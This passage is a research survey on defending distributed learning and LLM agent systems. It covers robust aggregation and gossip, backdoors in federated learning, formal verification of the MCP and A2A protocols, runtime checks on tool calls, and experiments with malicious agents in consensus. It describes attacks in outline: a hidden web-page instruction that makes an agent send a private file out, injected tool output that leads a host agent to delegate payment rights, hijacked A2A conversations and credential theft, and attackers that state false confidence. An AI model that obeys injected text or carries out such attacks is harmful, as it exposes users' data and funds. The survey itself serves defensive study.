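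The best aggregation rule depends on the threat model. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) conclude that simple averaging withstands wrong labels better than robust rules do when participants have different data. Participants with wrong labels still calculate their updates correctly, which limits how extreme the updates can be. If attackers send a mixture of more damaging updates, robust rules are necessary, but differences in the data still weaken them. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) tested aggregation rules with 25 participants and six kinds of attack at once. Accuracy fell under every rule as the honest participants' data grew more varied, and again when the number of attackers rose from 6 to 12.

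Large systems often ask only some participants for an update in each round, so the number of attackers varies from round to round. In another test from *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, 15 of 50 participants (30%) were attackers and the server sampled 20 at a time. Multi-Krum's accuracy fell to 22.5% and varied widely. With random sampling, attackers make up at least half the sample in about 1.4% of rounds, which gives about a 76% chance of this happening at least once in a hundred rounds.

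### Gossip without a server

In gossip learning, each participant merges what it receives from its neighbours, and no server sees all the updates. Participant *i* moves its parameters *xᵢ* part of the way towards those of its neighbours:

*xᵢ* → *xᵢ* − η Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)

Here *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the link between *i* and *j*, and η is the step size. This rule is linear, so one compromised neighbour can move *xᵢ* anywhere, and the damage then spreads through the network.

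Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, make gossip robust by limiting the differences *xᵢ* − *xⱼ* between neighbours' values. Suppose a participant allows for one compromised neighbour, and its differences from five neighbours have sizes 1, 1, 2, 3 and 100. The rule shortens any difference longer than the second largest to that size, so the 100 becomes a 3. In general, if all links have weight 1 and up to *b* neighbours may be compromised, the limit is the size of the 2*b*-th largest difference.

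The number of honest participants is not enough to guarantee success, because they may be poorly connected to each other. Gaucher and colleagues measure this with the algebraic connectivity μ of the network that remains when the compromised participants are removed. It is an eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the links, and it is small if the network is easy to split into two weakly linked parts. Let *b* now be the largest total weight of compromised neighbours that any honest participant has. They prove two results:

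- No algorithm can guarantee an improvement on every network with a given μ and *b* if μ ≤ 2*b*.
- Their practical rule guarantees an improvement if μ > 4*b*.

If all participants are linked to each other, the first result requires fewer than a third of them to be compromised, which matches the bound for Byzantine agreement. The second requires fewer than a fifth.

A ring does far worse. If one module is compromised in a ring of five with two-way links, the other four form a chain with μ ≈ 0.59, which is less than 2*b* = 2. If all five were linked to each other, μ would be 4, which is enough for the first condition but just short of the second. With six fully linked modules and one compromised, μ is 5 and the practical rule works. Because the ring fails the first condition, μ and *b* alone can't support a guarantee, though some algorithm might still work on it.

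Even when the conditions hold, repeated gossip can pull the honest participants away from their original average, a problem that a central server avoids. Each step brings them closer together but also lets the attackers shift their average a little. One step always reduces the total error, but after many steps the honest participants may agree almost perfectly on parameters that are further from the original average than their own were at the start. Because of such lasting errors, *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying the compromised machines first and then training without them.

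Experiments with decentralised learning in 2026 generally report better results for the newest methods, but their settings differ too much to rank the methods. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), participants keep a long-term record of each other's reputation. When 20% of them made small-shift attacks, the method reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 58.4% for Krum. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) uses a consensus protocol to select a common set of updates. In tests with 7 or 10 nodes, participants that trained on wrong labels reduced accuracy only modestly.

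*FedSharp* (2026) tests with both attackers and a noisy communication channel. Its method reached 94.8% when participants had similar data and 93.5% when they didn't, while an older method, Basil, reached 29.4% and 35.0%. Much of this difference is due to the noise. In one test, Basil fell to random guessing even with no attackers.

### Machine-checked proofs

The theorems about Krum, mixing and gossip were proved by hand. Researchers have so far used proof assistants to check simpler, related rules. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) uses the proof assistant Coq to verify W-MSR, an algorithm in which each agent holds one number and tries to reach agreement with the others. At each step, an agent discards up to *F* of the highest values above its own and up to *F* of the lowest values below it, then takes a weighted average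 of what remains.

The main theorem is that, with at most *F* malicious agents, the honest ones always converge on a common value if and only if the network is (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robust. This means that, for every two non-overlapping groups of agents, the members that receive values from at least *F* + 1 agents outside their own group include all of either group or total at least *F* + 1 across both. The original ring of AI modules fails this condition for *F* = 1 because each module receives values from only one other.

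Three fully connected agents pass the test for *F* = 1, even though Byzantine agreement is impossible when one of three agents is Byzantine. The two results don't conflict because this proof assumes that a malicious agent sends the same value to everyone. Suppose one honest agent holds 0, the other holds 10, and the attacker always sends 0. The first agent discards the 10 and stays at 0. The second discards one of the two 0s and averages the other with its own 10, moving towards 0. If the attacker could send 0 to the first agent and 10 to the second, neither honest agent would ever change its value.

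The proof took six person-months and about 11,000 lines, and it exposed gaps in the original proof. For example, the original wording didn't make clear whether the equivalence was meant to hold separately for each choice of attackers and starting values. It does not hold that way, because honest agents in a badly connected network may still agree if the attackers do nothing harmful. The verified theorem assumes a fixed network and exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round their numbers.

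Two other Coq projects concern averages of data with outliers. *Trimming Data Sets* proves that the trimmed mean is robust, and Barrett, Bruni and colleagues verify another algorithm for estimating a mean. None of these proofs covers the training of a learned model.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a system that produces cryptographic proof that the merged result comes from exactly the updates it accepted. This can expose a server that tampers with the merge, but it doesn't establish that the merging rule is good or that the accepted updates are harmless.

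### Why convergence doesn't exclude a backdoor

The convergence theorems concern the honest participants' average error on their own data. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in those data does not affect that error, so a model with a backdoor can satisfy the same theorem as a model without one.

Keeping each parameter within the honest range doesn't exclude a backdoor either, since what a learned model does depends on how its parameters combine. Suppose three honest updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Taking the median of each parameter gives a merged update of (0, 0, 0). This is not a weighted average of the honest updates, because the parameters of any such average add up to 1. Gaucher and colleagues note that keeping the result among the weighted averages of honest values, using repeated gossip, requires at least (*d* + 2)*f* + 1 participants, where *d* is the number of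 parameters and *f* is the number of attackers. With a million parameters and one attacker, the minimum is 1,000,003.

Selecting one whole update avoids such combinations, but that update may be the attacker's and contain the backdoor. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) reports that attackers can still plant a backdoor by tailoring their updates to Krum's selection rule. Agreement among the participants doesn't prevent backdoors either. *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (2026) proves that nodes reach consistent conclusions about where updates came from if fewer than a third of the full nodes are Byzantine, but cautions that its results "do not assert semantic validity".

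Experiments can also miss a backdoor if they measure only accuracy on normal inputs, which a successful backdoor would leave intact. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* includes a backdoor attack among its tests but reports only accuracy on normal images.

ARGUS, a method from Biswas and colleagues, looks for backdoors directly. A node that receives a learned model searches for a small patch of pixels that makes the model give the same label to many different images. This search alone produces false alarms, because a participant whose photographs are mostly of dogs, for example, may send an update that leans towards "dog" without any malice. The node therefore requests the patches found by the sender's other neighbours. Patches found for a real trigger tend to look alike, while those from false alarms tend to be unrelated. The node rejects the update if enough neighbours confirm its finding, and eventually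 excludes a sender whose updates keep failing. The number of confirmations has to exceed the expected number of attackers, because otherwise the attackers could frame an honest participant.

In experiments by Biswas and colleagues, ARGUS reduced the backdoor's success rate from over 70% to below 7%. Accuracy on normal images stayed within five percentage points of that achieved by a defence with perfect knowledge of the attackers. The method assumes that the trigger is a small patch, that all attackers use the same one, and that every node has enough honest neighbours to act as witnesses. The one-way ring of AI modules has no such witnesses, since each module sends its learned model to only one other. Biswas and colleagues prove that training converges at a competitive rate when the filter works with high probability, but their evidence that the filter catches backdoors is experimental.

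## Verifying the protocols that language-model agents use

Agents built on large language models mostly send each other text and requests for action instead of learned models, so a bad message can do immediate harm, such as making the receiver delete a file or pay the wrong person. Many of these agents communicate through a few public protocols, and since late 2025 researchers have applied formal methods to those protocols.

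### How the systems fit together

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) uses the example of a financial planner. A user asks it to create a budget and invest $1,000. The host agent, which deals with the user, divides the request into sub-tasks and assigns them to a data agent that gathers market data, a planning agent that calculates the risk and a transaction agent that makes the investment.

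Each agent combines a language model with ordinary software. The language model reads the text it has received so far, called its context, and writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for the software to run a named function with specified inputs. The software runs the function and adds the output to the context, and the cycle repeats.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to its tools. Each MCP server describes its tools in a standard form, so developers don't need separate code for every combination of agent and tool. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. In the example, the host agent delegates through A2A, and the transaction agent uses MCP to reach a bank's software.

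*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two protocols assume different amounts of trust. An MCP host controls its servers, whereas an A2A agent is an independent peer that often belongs to another organisation and keeps its reasoning, memory and tools hidden. A client chooses a peer by reading its Agent Card, in which the peer describes its own identity and skills.

### Where an attacker gets in

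An attacker may control a tool server, a peer agent or only a web page. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an attack pattern that the security firm Snyk reported. An agent uses two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files to plain text. The user asks for a summary of a page that contains a hidden instruction. The language model treats the instruction as part of its task, reads a private file through the second server and sends the contents out through the first.

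This is a prompt injection, an attack in which text that a language model should treat only as data changes what the model does. Both servers work correctly and every message has the right form. Like a module that trains on poisoned data, the agent has intact software, but an attacker influences its actions.

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) gives the Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the network, three further powers. The attacker can put instructions into a tool's output, overstate what a tool or agent is authorised to do, and pass on more rights than were originally granted.

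### The language model as a free choice

A formal model of an agent can allow the language model to make any choice that the surrounding software permits, as in the AgentVerify method. Dantas and colleagues describe models of this kind, whose states record facts such as the tool calls made so far and whether the user has logged in.

Suppose a shop's agent can check a customer's identity, look up an order and issue a refund. In every state, the formal model lets the language model call any permitted tool or stop. If the software refuses to look up an order until the identity check has succeeded, AG(lookup → identified) is true whatever the language model does, even if an attacker has written its entire context. If the rule appears only in the language model's instructions, the property is false because the formal model includes runs that violate the rule.

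This approach works well for safety properties but poorly for liveness. A language model that can choose any action may stop early or repeat the same call forever, so AF refunded is false unless the software forces progress. A counterexample may also depend on a choice that the real language model would almost never make.

Probabilities could help separate likely failures from unlikely ones. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which uses recorded runs to estimate the probability of each transition. But an attacker can change how often the language model makes each choice, so estimates from ordinary runs may be wrong during an attack. *BEAVER* (2025) analyses the language model itself and calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that its response to a given prompt has a stated property. But each new prompt in an agent includes the latest tool output, so an attacker who controls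 that output can make the prompt differ from the one that was checked.

### Thirty properties on paper

Allegrini and colleagues offer a general description of agent systems that covers both protocols. One formal model describes the host agent, and another follows a sub-task from creation to completion, cancellation or permanent error. They state 16 temporal properties for the first and 14 for the second, including these:

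| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every request eventually gets a response | AG(request → AF response) |
| The host uses only tools and agents that have passed validation | AG(invoke → validated) |
| A sub-task starts only after those it depends on are complete | AG(invokeᵢ → every parent of *i* is complete) |
| The user gets a response only after every sub-task has started | AG(response → every sub-task has started) |
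| A sub-task in permanent error stays there | AG(error → AX error), where AX means "in every next state" |

Allegrini and colleagues did not check any of the 30 properties on a running system. They argue that the properties would limit various attacks, but leave it to future work to derive formal models from code and look for violations.

Even a small check would have been useful, because the properties in the table can conflict. Suppose the planning agent is compromised and fails every time, until the host runs out of retries and alternatives. The risk calculation then stays in error, so the investment, which depends on it, can never start. Because the host is not allowed to respond until every sub-task has started, the user never gets a response, which violates the first property. The designers could avoid this by letting the host make a new plan or report a failure even when some sub-tasks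 have not started.

The validation rule depends on a validation module that Allegrini and colleagues assume is correct. The rule would not necessarily stop the Snyk attack, because a server that fetches web pages can pass every test and still deliver a page that an attacker wrote.

### Attacks that cross from one protocol to another

Zheng and Zhang extracted the rules from each protocol's documents and recorded whether each rule was mandatory, recommended or optional. They then translated the rules into TLA+, a formal specification language, and ran a model checker on the result. They classified every event in the model as an action of the protocol, the environment or the attacker, so a counterexample shows whether the failure requires an attack.

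They checked MCP, A2A and three other agent protocols against 11 security principles and found 33 violations. One principle limits delegation:

*delegation*[*A*][*B*] ⊆ *original_caps*[*A*]

Under this rule, agent *A* may give agent *B* only rights that *A* had originally. If *A* starts with the rights to read accounts and make payments, it may give *B* the right to make payments. *B* may not pass that right on to a third agent, because *B* did not have it originally. A2A has no such rule, so the checker found a run in which a compromised agent passes on more rights than it should.

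The researchers then joined protocols in pairs through a bridge, which is whatever software carries information from one to the other. A host agent that uses both MCP and A2A is a bridge. Across five such combinations they checked 21 properties, and 20 failed. They withheld the full counterexamples until the disclosure period ends, but the later paper by Zheng and colleagues outlines one that starts in MCP and ends in A2A. With some illustrative rights filled in, it goes like this:

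1. A host agent can read accounts and make payments. A second agent has only the right to read accounts.
2. The host calls an MCP tool, and the output contains an injected instruction.
3. The bridge copies the output, unfiltered, into the context that the host uses when it delegates tasks. The formal model marks the bridge as compromised.
4. The host delegates the right to make payments to the second agent through A2A.
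5. The second agent now has more than its original grant. This violates the property that a compromised bridge must not enlarge anyone's rights in the other protocol.

A formal model of MCP alone can show only that tool output may change what an agent does, because the model doesn't include delegation. Modeling A2A alone can show that rights may spread too far, but that model has no tool output, and in the reported counterexample an attacker has to spread the rights by acting within A2A. When the two models are run together, the attacker needs only to influence a tool's output.

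Adding the delegation rule to A2A would not prevent the run in this example, because the host had the right to make payments. The cause might not appear in the logs either, because the bridge between MCP and A2A is outside both protocols. MCP's log could show an ordinary tool call, and A2A's log could show an ordinary delegation.

If one protocol requires the user's consent before a sensitive action and another doesn't, an attacker can avoid the check by having the bridge send the request through the second. All five properties failed in a chain of MCP servers, where one server passes requests to another. The client trusts the first server and can't check the servers behind it.

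None of the protocols specifies what a bridge may do, so a formal model built from their rules will violate almost any restriction on bridges. The failure rate of 20 out of 21 therefore shows that developers have to supply these restrictions themselves, not how many products are vulnerable. The search covered only two or three agents and two rights, so a passed check doesn't rule out violations with more of either, but the counterexamples are still valid.

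### Replaying counterexamples on real software

Zheng and colleagues extended this work with AgentThread, a tool that checks eight combinations of protocols. Of the 43 security properties checked, 30 failed. Twelve of the 43 are basic requirements for the bridge, such as not fabricating a login. If all 12 held, 30 of the other 31 failed, which is close to the earlier failure rate.

These formal models list explicitly what each bridge may read, write and do, so a counterexample shows which permission made the attack possible. The Snyk attack, for example, needs a bridge that can both read files and use the network. A designer could block it by removing either permission.

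AgentThread also tests whether a counterexample works on real software. Developers usually add a protocol to their programs with a software development kit, a package of ready-made code. For each kit, the researchers wrote an adapter that turns every event in the formal model into a call to the real code. The tool replays the counterexample one event at a time and checks the same property after each step. Where it can't replay a run, the researchers inspect the code for any function that could enforce the property. Finding none is weaker evidence than a successful replay, because a finished product might provide the protection elsewhere.

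The study includes 80 tests of kits, reference servers and combinations. Checked individually, the five protocols had 35 specification failures, and tests confirmed 12 of these in software. According to the detailed results, all five protocols failed the checks on withdrawing credentials, obtaining consent, keeping complete records and defaulting to a safe state after an error.

MCP's documents require servers to remove harmful content from tool outputs, but the official kit broke this rule by passing five different injected texts through unchanged. A2A's kit doesn't limit delegation, but A2A never required it to, so Zheng and colleagues classify this as a gap in the design. The maintainers of MCP's kit can correct the violation, but only A2A's designers can add the missing rule.

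Nine of ten findings for MCP and A2A appeared in both the formal model and the software. In the tenth, the web connection provided a protection that MCP's session rules lacked, so the formal model overstated the weakness of the whole system. Tests of chained MCP servers and of MCP with a protocol for code editors also confirmed failures. The researchers did not replay the run from MCP to A2A on a real bridge, so the only evidence for it is a counterexample in a formal model.

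The replays show that injected text can reach a language model, but not how often the model obeys it. They also apply only to particular versions. For example, Zheng and colleagues tested version 0.3.25 of A2A's kit, whereas Lotfi and colleagues analysed version 1.0.0 of its specification.

It is unclear who should fix many of the failures. Zheng and colleagues recorded 32 gaps in responsibility, and in 18 of them a specification assigns a duty to someone but the kit cannot enforce it. No protocol assigns responsibility for the bridge.

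### Attackers who follow every rule

Lotfi and colleagues assume an attacker who follows the whole A2A specification, including its recommendations, and turns on every optional safeguard. This attacker counts as an honest agent under the usual definition, so a limit on the number of compromised agents offers no protection. Other agents also can't identify the attacker by looking for broken rules. If such an attacker can cause harm, the protocol has to change.

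Their method, A2ABreak, uses language models to extract 929 statements from the specification. It combines the 283 that describe states or transitions into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. The states cover six stages, from finding an agent and logging in to completing the task. The researchers report 11 vulnerabilities and describe three in detail:

- **Conversations without owners.** An agent can keep a client's information from one task to the next under a shared identifier. A2A doesn't tie the identifier to the client who created it. Another client who knows the identifier can join the conversation, receive answers based on the first client's data and influence later answers.
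- **Lost identities.** Suppose a user delegates a task to agent *A*, which passes it to *B*, which passes it to *C*. If *C* asks for permission to use an account, the user sees a request from *A* and can't tell who made it. If *B* is malicious, it can keep the credentials that the user sends back.
- **Unverified skills.** An agent can advertise skills it doesn't have, receive confidential data and return invented results. A digital signature on its Agent Card shows who published the card but not whether the claims are true.

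Other vulnerabilities affect liveness. Agents can delegate to each other in a circle so that none of them finishes, and a task that pauses for more information has no deadline.

A language model, rather than a model checker, searched for these flaws. It examined the state machine in five separate runs and proposed 17 candidates. An automated review rejected one, and the researchers found that 11 of the rest were genuine, four were false and one was a duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 11/15, or 73.3%. The researchers also report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of genuine flaws found), of 84.6%. That score is possible only if recall is 100%, so the calculation must leave out any flaws that the method never proposed. The list of 11 may well be incomplete.

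The state machine itself may contain mistakes. On 14 older protocols with known state machines, the same method recovered about 70% of the transitions on average, but only 32% of the transitions it produced matched the reference. The researchers attribute the 32% figure mainly to reference diagrams that omit behaviour the specifications allow.

The evidence is stronger for the three vulnerabilities above. The researchers built separate formal models in TLA+ and Alloy, a language for describing objects and the relations between them. In each case, the checker found a counterexample despite A2A's existing protections, and the property held once the researchers added a fix. The fixes give every conversation an owner, attach a signed record of the user and the chain of delegation to each task, and have a third party certify skills.

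### Labels that follow the data

Sensitive data can also leak without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain why, revealing the appointment.

Each tool behaved correctly, so a rule about individual tools would not catch the leak. Doshi and colleagues propose an approach called information-flow control, in which MCP servers attach labels to their tools and data. Separate labels indicate whether data are confidential, whether they come from a trusted source, and what a tool can do, such as read data or send them outside the organisation. The system can then block any flow of private data to a tool that sends information outside, or ask the user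 to confirm it.

Labels have to follow data through the language model. Usually, anything derived from private data is also labeled private. But a language model reads its whole context at once, so everything it writes after seeing the appointment might depend on it. A strict system would block every later email, including a harmless notice of the new meeting time. Doshi and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid this, such as hiding unrelated events before the language model writes the email, or allowing messages from approved templates.

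An Alloy model represents the labels, tools and messages, and Alloy's analyser searches every run up to a fixed length. Without restrictions, the analyser quickly found runs in which private data reached an outside email, but it found none once the restrictions were added. It also confirmed that the restricted agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants.

The result is about the labels, which may not match the data. A compromised server could label private data as public or an attacker's text as trusted, much as the impersonator in the ring of AI modules claims that a worthless learned model is of high quality. Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies use only certified tools or trusted suppliers, but they do not solve the problem for public marketplaces. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

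### Checking each call as it happens

When a system has too many states to search, developers can check its actions one at a time. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, do this with Agent-C, which examines each tool call before the software runs it. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent may look up an order only if it has already identified the customer who owns it. Writing *callₜ* for the tool call at step *t*, the rule is roughly:

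∀*t* (*callₜ* = lookup → ∃*t′* < *t* (*callₜ′* = identify ∧ the identified customer owns the order))

Agent-C keeps a record of all calls and their results. When the language model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record and checks whether any continuation of the record could satisfy the rules. It uses a solver for this check, which is a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If no continuation could satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call and the language model tries again. After too many failures, Agent-C records an error instead of running a forbidden call.

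Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfies the rules in this sense, it still satisfies them after any call that Agent-C allows. The theorem doesn't depend on how the language model works, so it also applies to commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

Agent-C's guarantee is weaker for rules about the future, such as a rule that an agent must eventually close any file it opens. Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent could close it later, but this "on some path" condition does not ensure that it will. If the session ends with the file still open, Agent-C can only report an error.

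Kamath and colleagues tested the method on 165 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and on additional tasks in which the customer tries to make the agent break the rules. With two leading language models of late 2025, it had these effects:

| Language model | Followed the rules, before and after | Completed the task within the rules, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
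| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

The theorem already implies perfect compliance with rules the developer has expressed correctly. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, because blocking calls could easily have made the agents less useful.

Agent-C does not search future runs, so it can't show in advance whether the agent will finish its work or whether the rules are enough to prevent harm. A model checker might find a harmful run in which every call satisfies every rule, but Agent-C would allow that run. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software with the same limitation for agents that negotiate through A2A. The software checks individual messages, which is fast enough for live use but proves nothing about the full state space.

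Agent-C also relies on tool developers to report the state of their systems accurately, and assumes that nothing else changes that state during a check. A compromised tool server could falsely report that a customer owns an order, and Agent-C would then allow the lookup. It therefore protects better against a manipulated language model or a dishonest customer than against a compromised tool.

Writing good rules is difficult too. *MENTOR* (2026) converts policy documents into temporal rules automatically, and suggests a permitted call when it blocks a forbidden one. It uses a second language model to interpret tasks and tool outputs written in ordinary language, so a misreading can cause a wrong decision even if the logic is correct. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests rules about call sequences on recorded runs, and concludes that such rules need reliable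 records of where data came from. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), the generic rules in that study raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. Rules for a particular application may do better, but someone has to write and maintain them.

If an agent under Agent-C's control delegates a task to another agent through A2A, the second agent's tool calls don't appear in the record. Agent-C can check the delegation request, but the second agent would need its own enforcement to prevent forbidden calls.

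## Experiments with malicious language-model agents

Formal models that let a language model make any permitted choice can't predict how often a malicious message will change a real language model's answer. Researchers measure this by running groups of real agents that include malicious ones, but the results cover only the attackers tested.

### Whether honest agents agree at all

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) first tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents with no malicious members. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round the agents sent each other a number and a short reason, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as valid agreement only if all the honest agents held the same number at the end and one of them had started with it.

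Ordinary software could solve this task in one round by having every agent take the lowest number it received. The language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, reached valid agreement in 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 16 agents did worse than groups of four (33.3% against 46.6%). Telling the agents that some members might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were. Most failures were timeouts, not agreement on a wrong number.

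These are small language models. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested six stronger ones from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, again without malicious members. In an easier task, four agents each knew one fact that affected how many workers to schedule in three roles. In a harder one, the facts held by six agents included one contract described twice and another that the client had cancelled. Every exchange lasted ten rounds, so no run could time out. Gao counted a group as accurate if its median was within one worker of the right answer in each role, and as agreeing if its members' own numbers were within one worker of each other in each role.

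When the agents explained their numbers, they were both accurate and in agreement in 91.7% of runs on the easier task. On the harder task they were accurate in 68.3% of runs and in agreement in 41.7%, but both in only 38.3%. The last figure ranged from 5% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Sonnet. Gao told the agents that the median would be the decision and never asked them to agree, so a group with an accurate median had succeeded even if its members disagreed. Agreement on a wrong answer is more worrying, and it occurred in 15.4% of groups on the harder task when agents sent numbers without explanations.

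### Adding malicious members

Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones that used Qwen3-14B, and ran each setting 25 times. The malicious agents could propose any number and invent reasons for it, but had to send everyone the same message. Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the rate of valid agreement. Nearly all the additional failures were timeouts, and invalid agreement stayed rare.

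The stopping rule probably accounts for some of this, because malicious agents vote too. If four of twelve agents are malicious and always vote to continue, the group stops only if all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round. A group can therefore settle on one number and still time out. The low rate of wrong agreement is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a group that seldom finishes has few chances to reach a wrong agreement.

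Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested groups of language-model agents against the classical bound, which requires the total number of agents to be more than three times the number of attackers (*n* > 3*f*). They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, all connected to each other, so the bound allows for up to seven attackers. The attackers pushed towards opposite ends of the range from 0 to 50. Agreement often failed well within the bound. In one set of trials, the honest agents reached agreement in one of ten trials when there were two attackers and in three of ten when there were four. These results don't contradict the theory, which guarantees that some algorithm will succeed, but not that agents with a written instruction to cooperate will find it.

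Anand and Pappas then added a filter that, like the trimmed mean, discarded the highest and lowest numbers before passing the rest to each language model. The honest agents agreed in nearly all of the 30 trials per setting, even with more attackers than the bound allows. This doesn't contradict the bound, which implies only that some attacker can defeat any algorithm once there are too many attackers. The attackers in these trials didn't know about the filter and sent the kind of extreme numbers it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker that sent numbers within the honest agents' range could get past it.

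The filter may also help for a reason unrelated to attacks. In ten trials with no attackers, removing six numbers from each end raised the success rate from 60% to 100%. This filtering leaves the language model only two or three numbers to consider, which makes agreement much easier. Agreement on any number counted as success, so the results don't show whether attackers influenced which number the group chose.

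The theorems behind these filters assume that an agent calculates its next value with a fixed formula, usually a weighted average. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this assumption on eight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In 73,080 controlled exchanges, the models sometimes became more certain than either agent had been, or moved away from the other agent's opinion. In a simulation of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, the network's algebraic connectivity (μ in the theorems about robust gossip) explained almost none of the variation in the outcome. With four of the eight models, the simulated population became confident of false claims on every network tested. A designer can keep a graph theorem's guarantee by having ordinary software calculate each new value, but this works only for answers that software can average.

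### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that built AgentThread, make the most striking claim of resistance in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They connected seven agents in a chain, a tree, a star, a layered network, a random network and a complete network. The classical bound allows only two of seven agents to be malicious, but with six labelled malicious, the group still answered ten arithmetic word problems correctly 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the network.

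However, these malicious agents were not trying to deceive anyone. The honest agent used GPT-4o-mini, and the others used an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The published prompts for both contain instructions to be a helpful assistant and solve the problem, but no instruction to lie. Before any discussion, 63% to 71% of all answers were correct. The honest agent gave at most one of every seven answers, so at least 57% to 67% of the "malicious" answers must have been correct.

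The task also differs from the one in the classical proof, where a follower that hears conflicting reports of a leader's order has only the messages as evidence and can't work out which report is true. One of the arithmetic problems asks how many geckos someone sold in two years, given that he sold 86 last year and twice as many the year before. An agent can calculate the answer, 258, without help from the other six, so if it ignored their messages, no number of liars could mislead it.

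The bound on Byzantine agreement concerns whether all honest agents reach the same decision. With six of seven agents compromised, only one honest agent remains, so this condition is met automatically. The experiment therefore measured accuracy on questions that agents can check, not Byzantine agreement.

Zheng and colleagues then developed a method that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, the agents state their own confidence. With this version, the group's answer was correct on 90% to 100% of the arithmetic problems, but on only 20% to 40% of a set of questions that sound sensitive but are harmless, such as a request for Minnie Mouse's home address.

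In another version, a trained classifier estimates confidence from the internal activity of each agent's language model. The six weaker agents now started with wrong answers every time, yet the group's answer was always correct. In a star network with a weaker agent at the centre, the protocol selected the correct answer even though only two of the seven agents finished with it, because those two had a higher average confidence than the supporters of any other answer. The method depends on honest access to every agent's internal activity, and an attacker who runs its own software could supply false readings.

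### Attackers that misstate their confidence

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the version in which agents state their confidence against a dishonest agent. In this version, an agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour states a higher confidence than its own. An attacker that always states the maximum confidence, 1.0, can therefore get every neighbour with a lower confidence to adopt its answer.

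Their alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), ignores what senders say about themselves. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score from 0 to 1. It then repeats these steps for six rounds:

1. Send the current answer to all neighbours.
2. Solve the problem independently, compare the result with each neighbour's answer, and score that answer from 0 to 1.
3. Discard up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
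4. Revise its own answer in light of those that remain, and score it again.

The method assumes that no reliable agent has more than *F* unreliable neighbours, whether malicious or weak. The network must also be (*F* + 1)-robust, which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. A complete network of seven agents meets this condition for *F* up to 3.

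Lee and colleagues prove that an agent never keeps an answer it scores below every honest agent's answer. They also prove that, after answers are discarded, at least one agent's messages can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. Neither result guarantees a correct answer, because the scores are a language model's judgements. The network condition doesn't prevent an honest agent from discarding all its honest neighbours' answers and keeping all the malicious ones. In a complete network of four honest agents and three attackers, this can happen if an honest agent gives the attackers' answers high scores and its three honest neighbours' answers lower scores than its own.

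The table gives the share of questions for which a majority of the honest agents ended with the correct answer, in complete networks of seven agents. In the first three rows, the group had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one attacker. In the last row, it had four strong agents and three attackers.

| Questions | Strong agents' language model | Stated confidence | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems (MATH) | GPT-4o-mini | 49.0% | 78.0% |
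| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0% | 93.3% |
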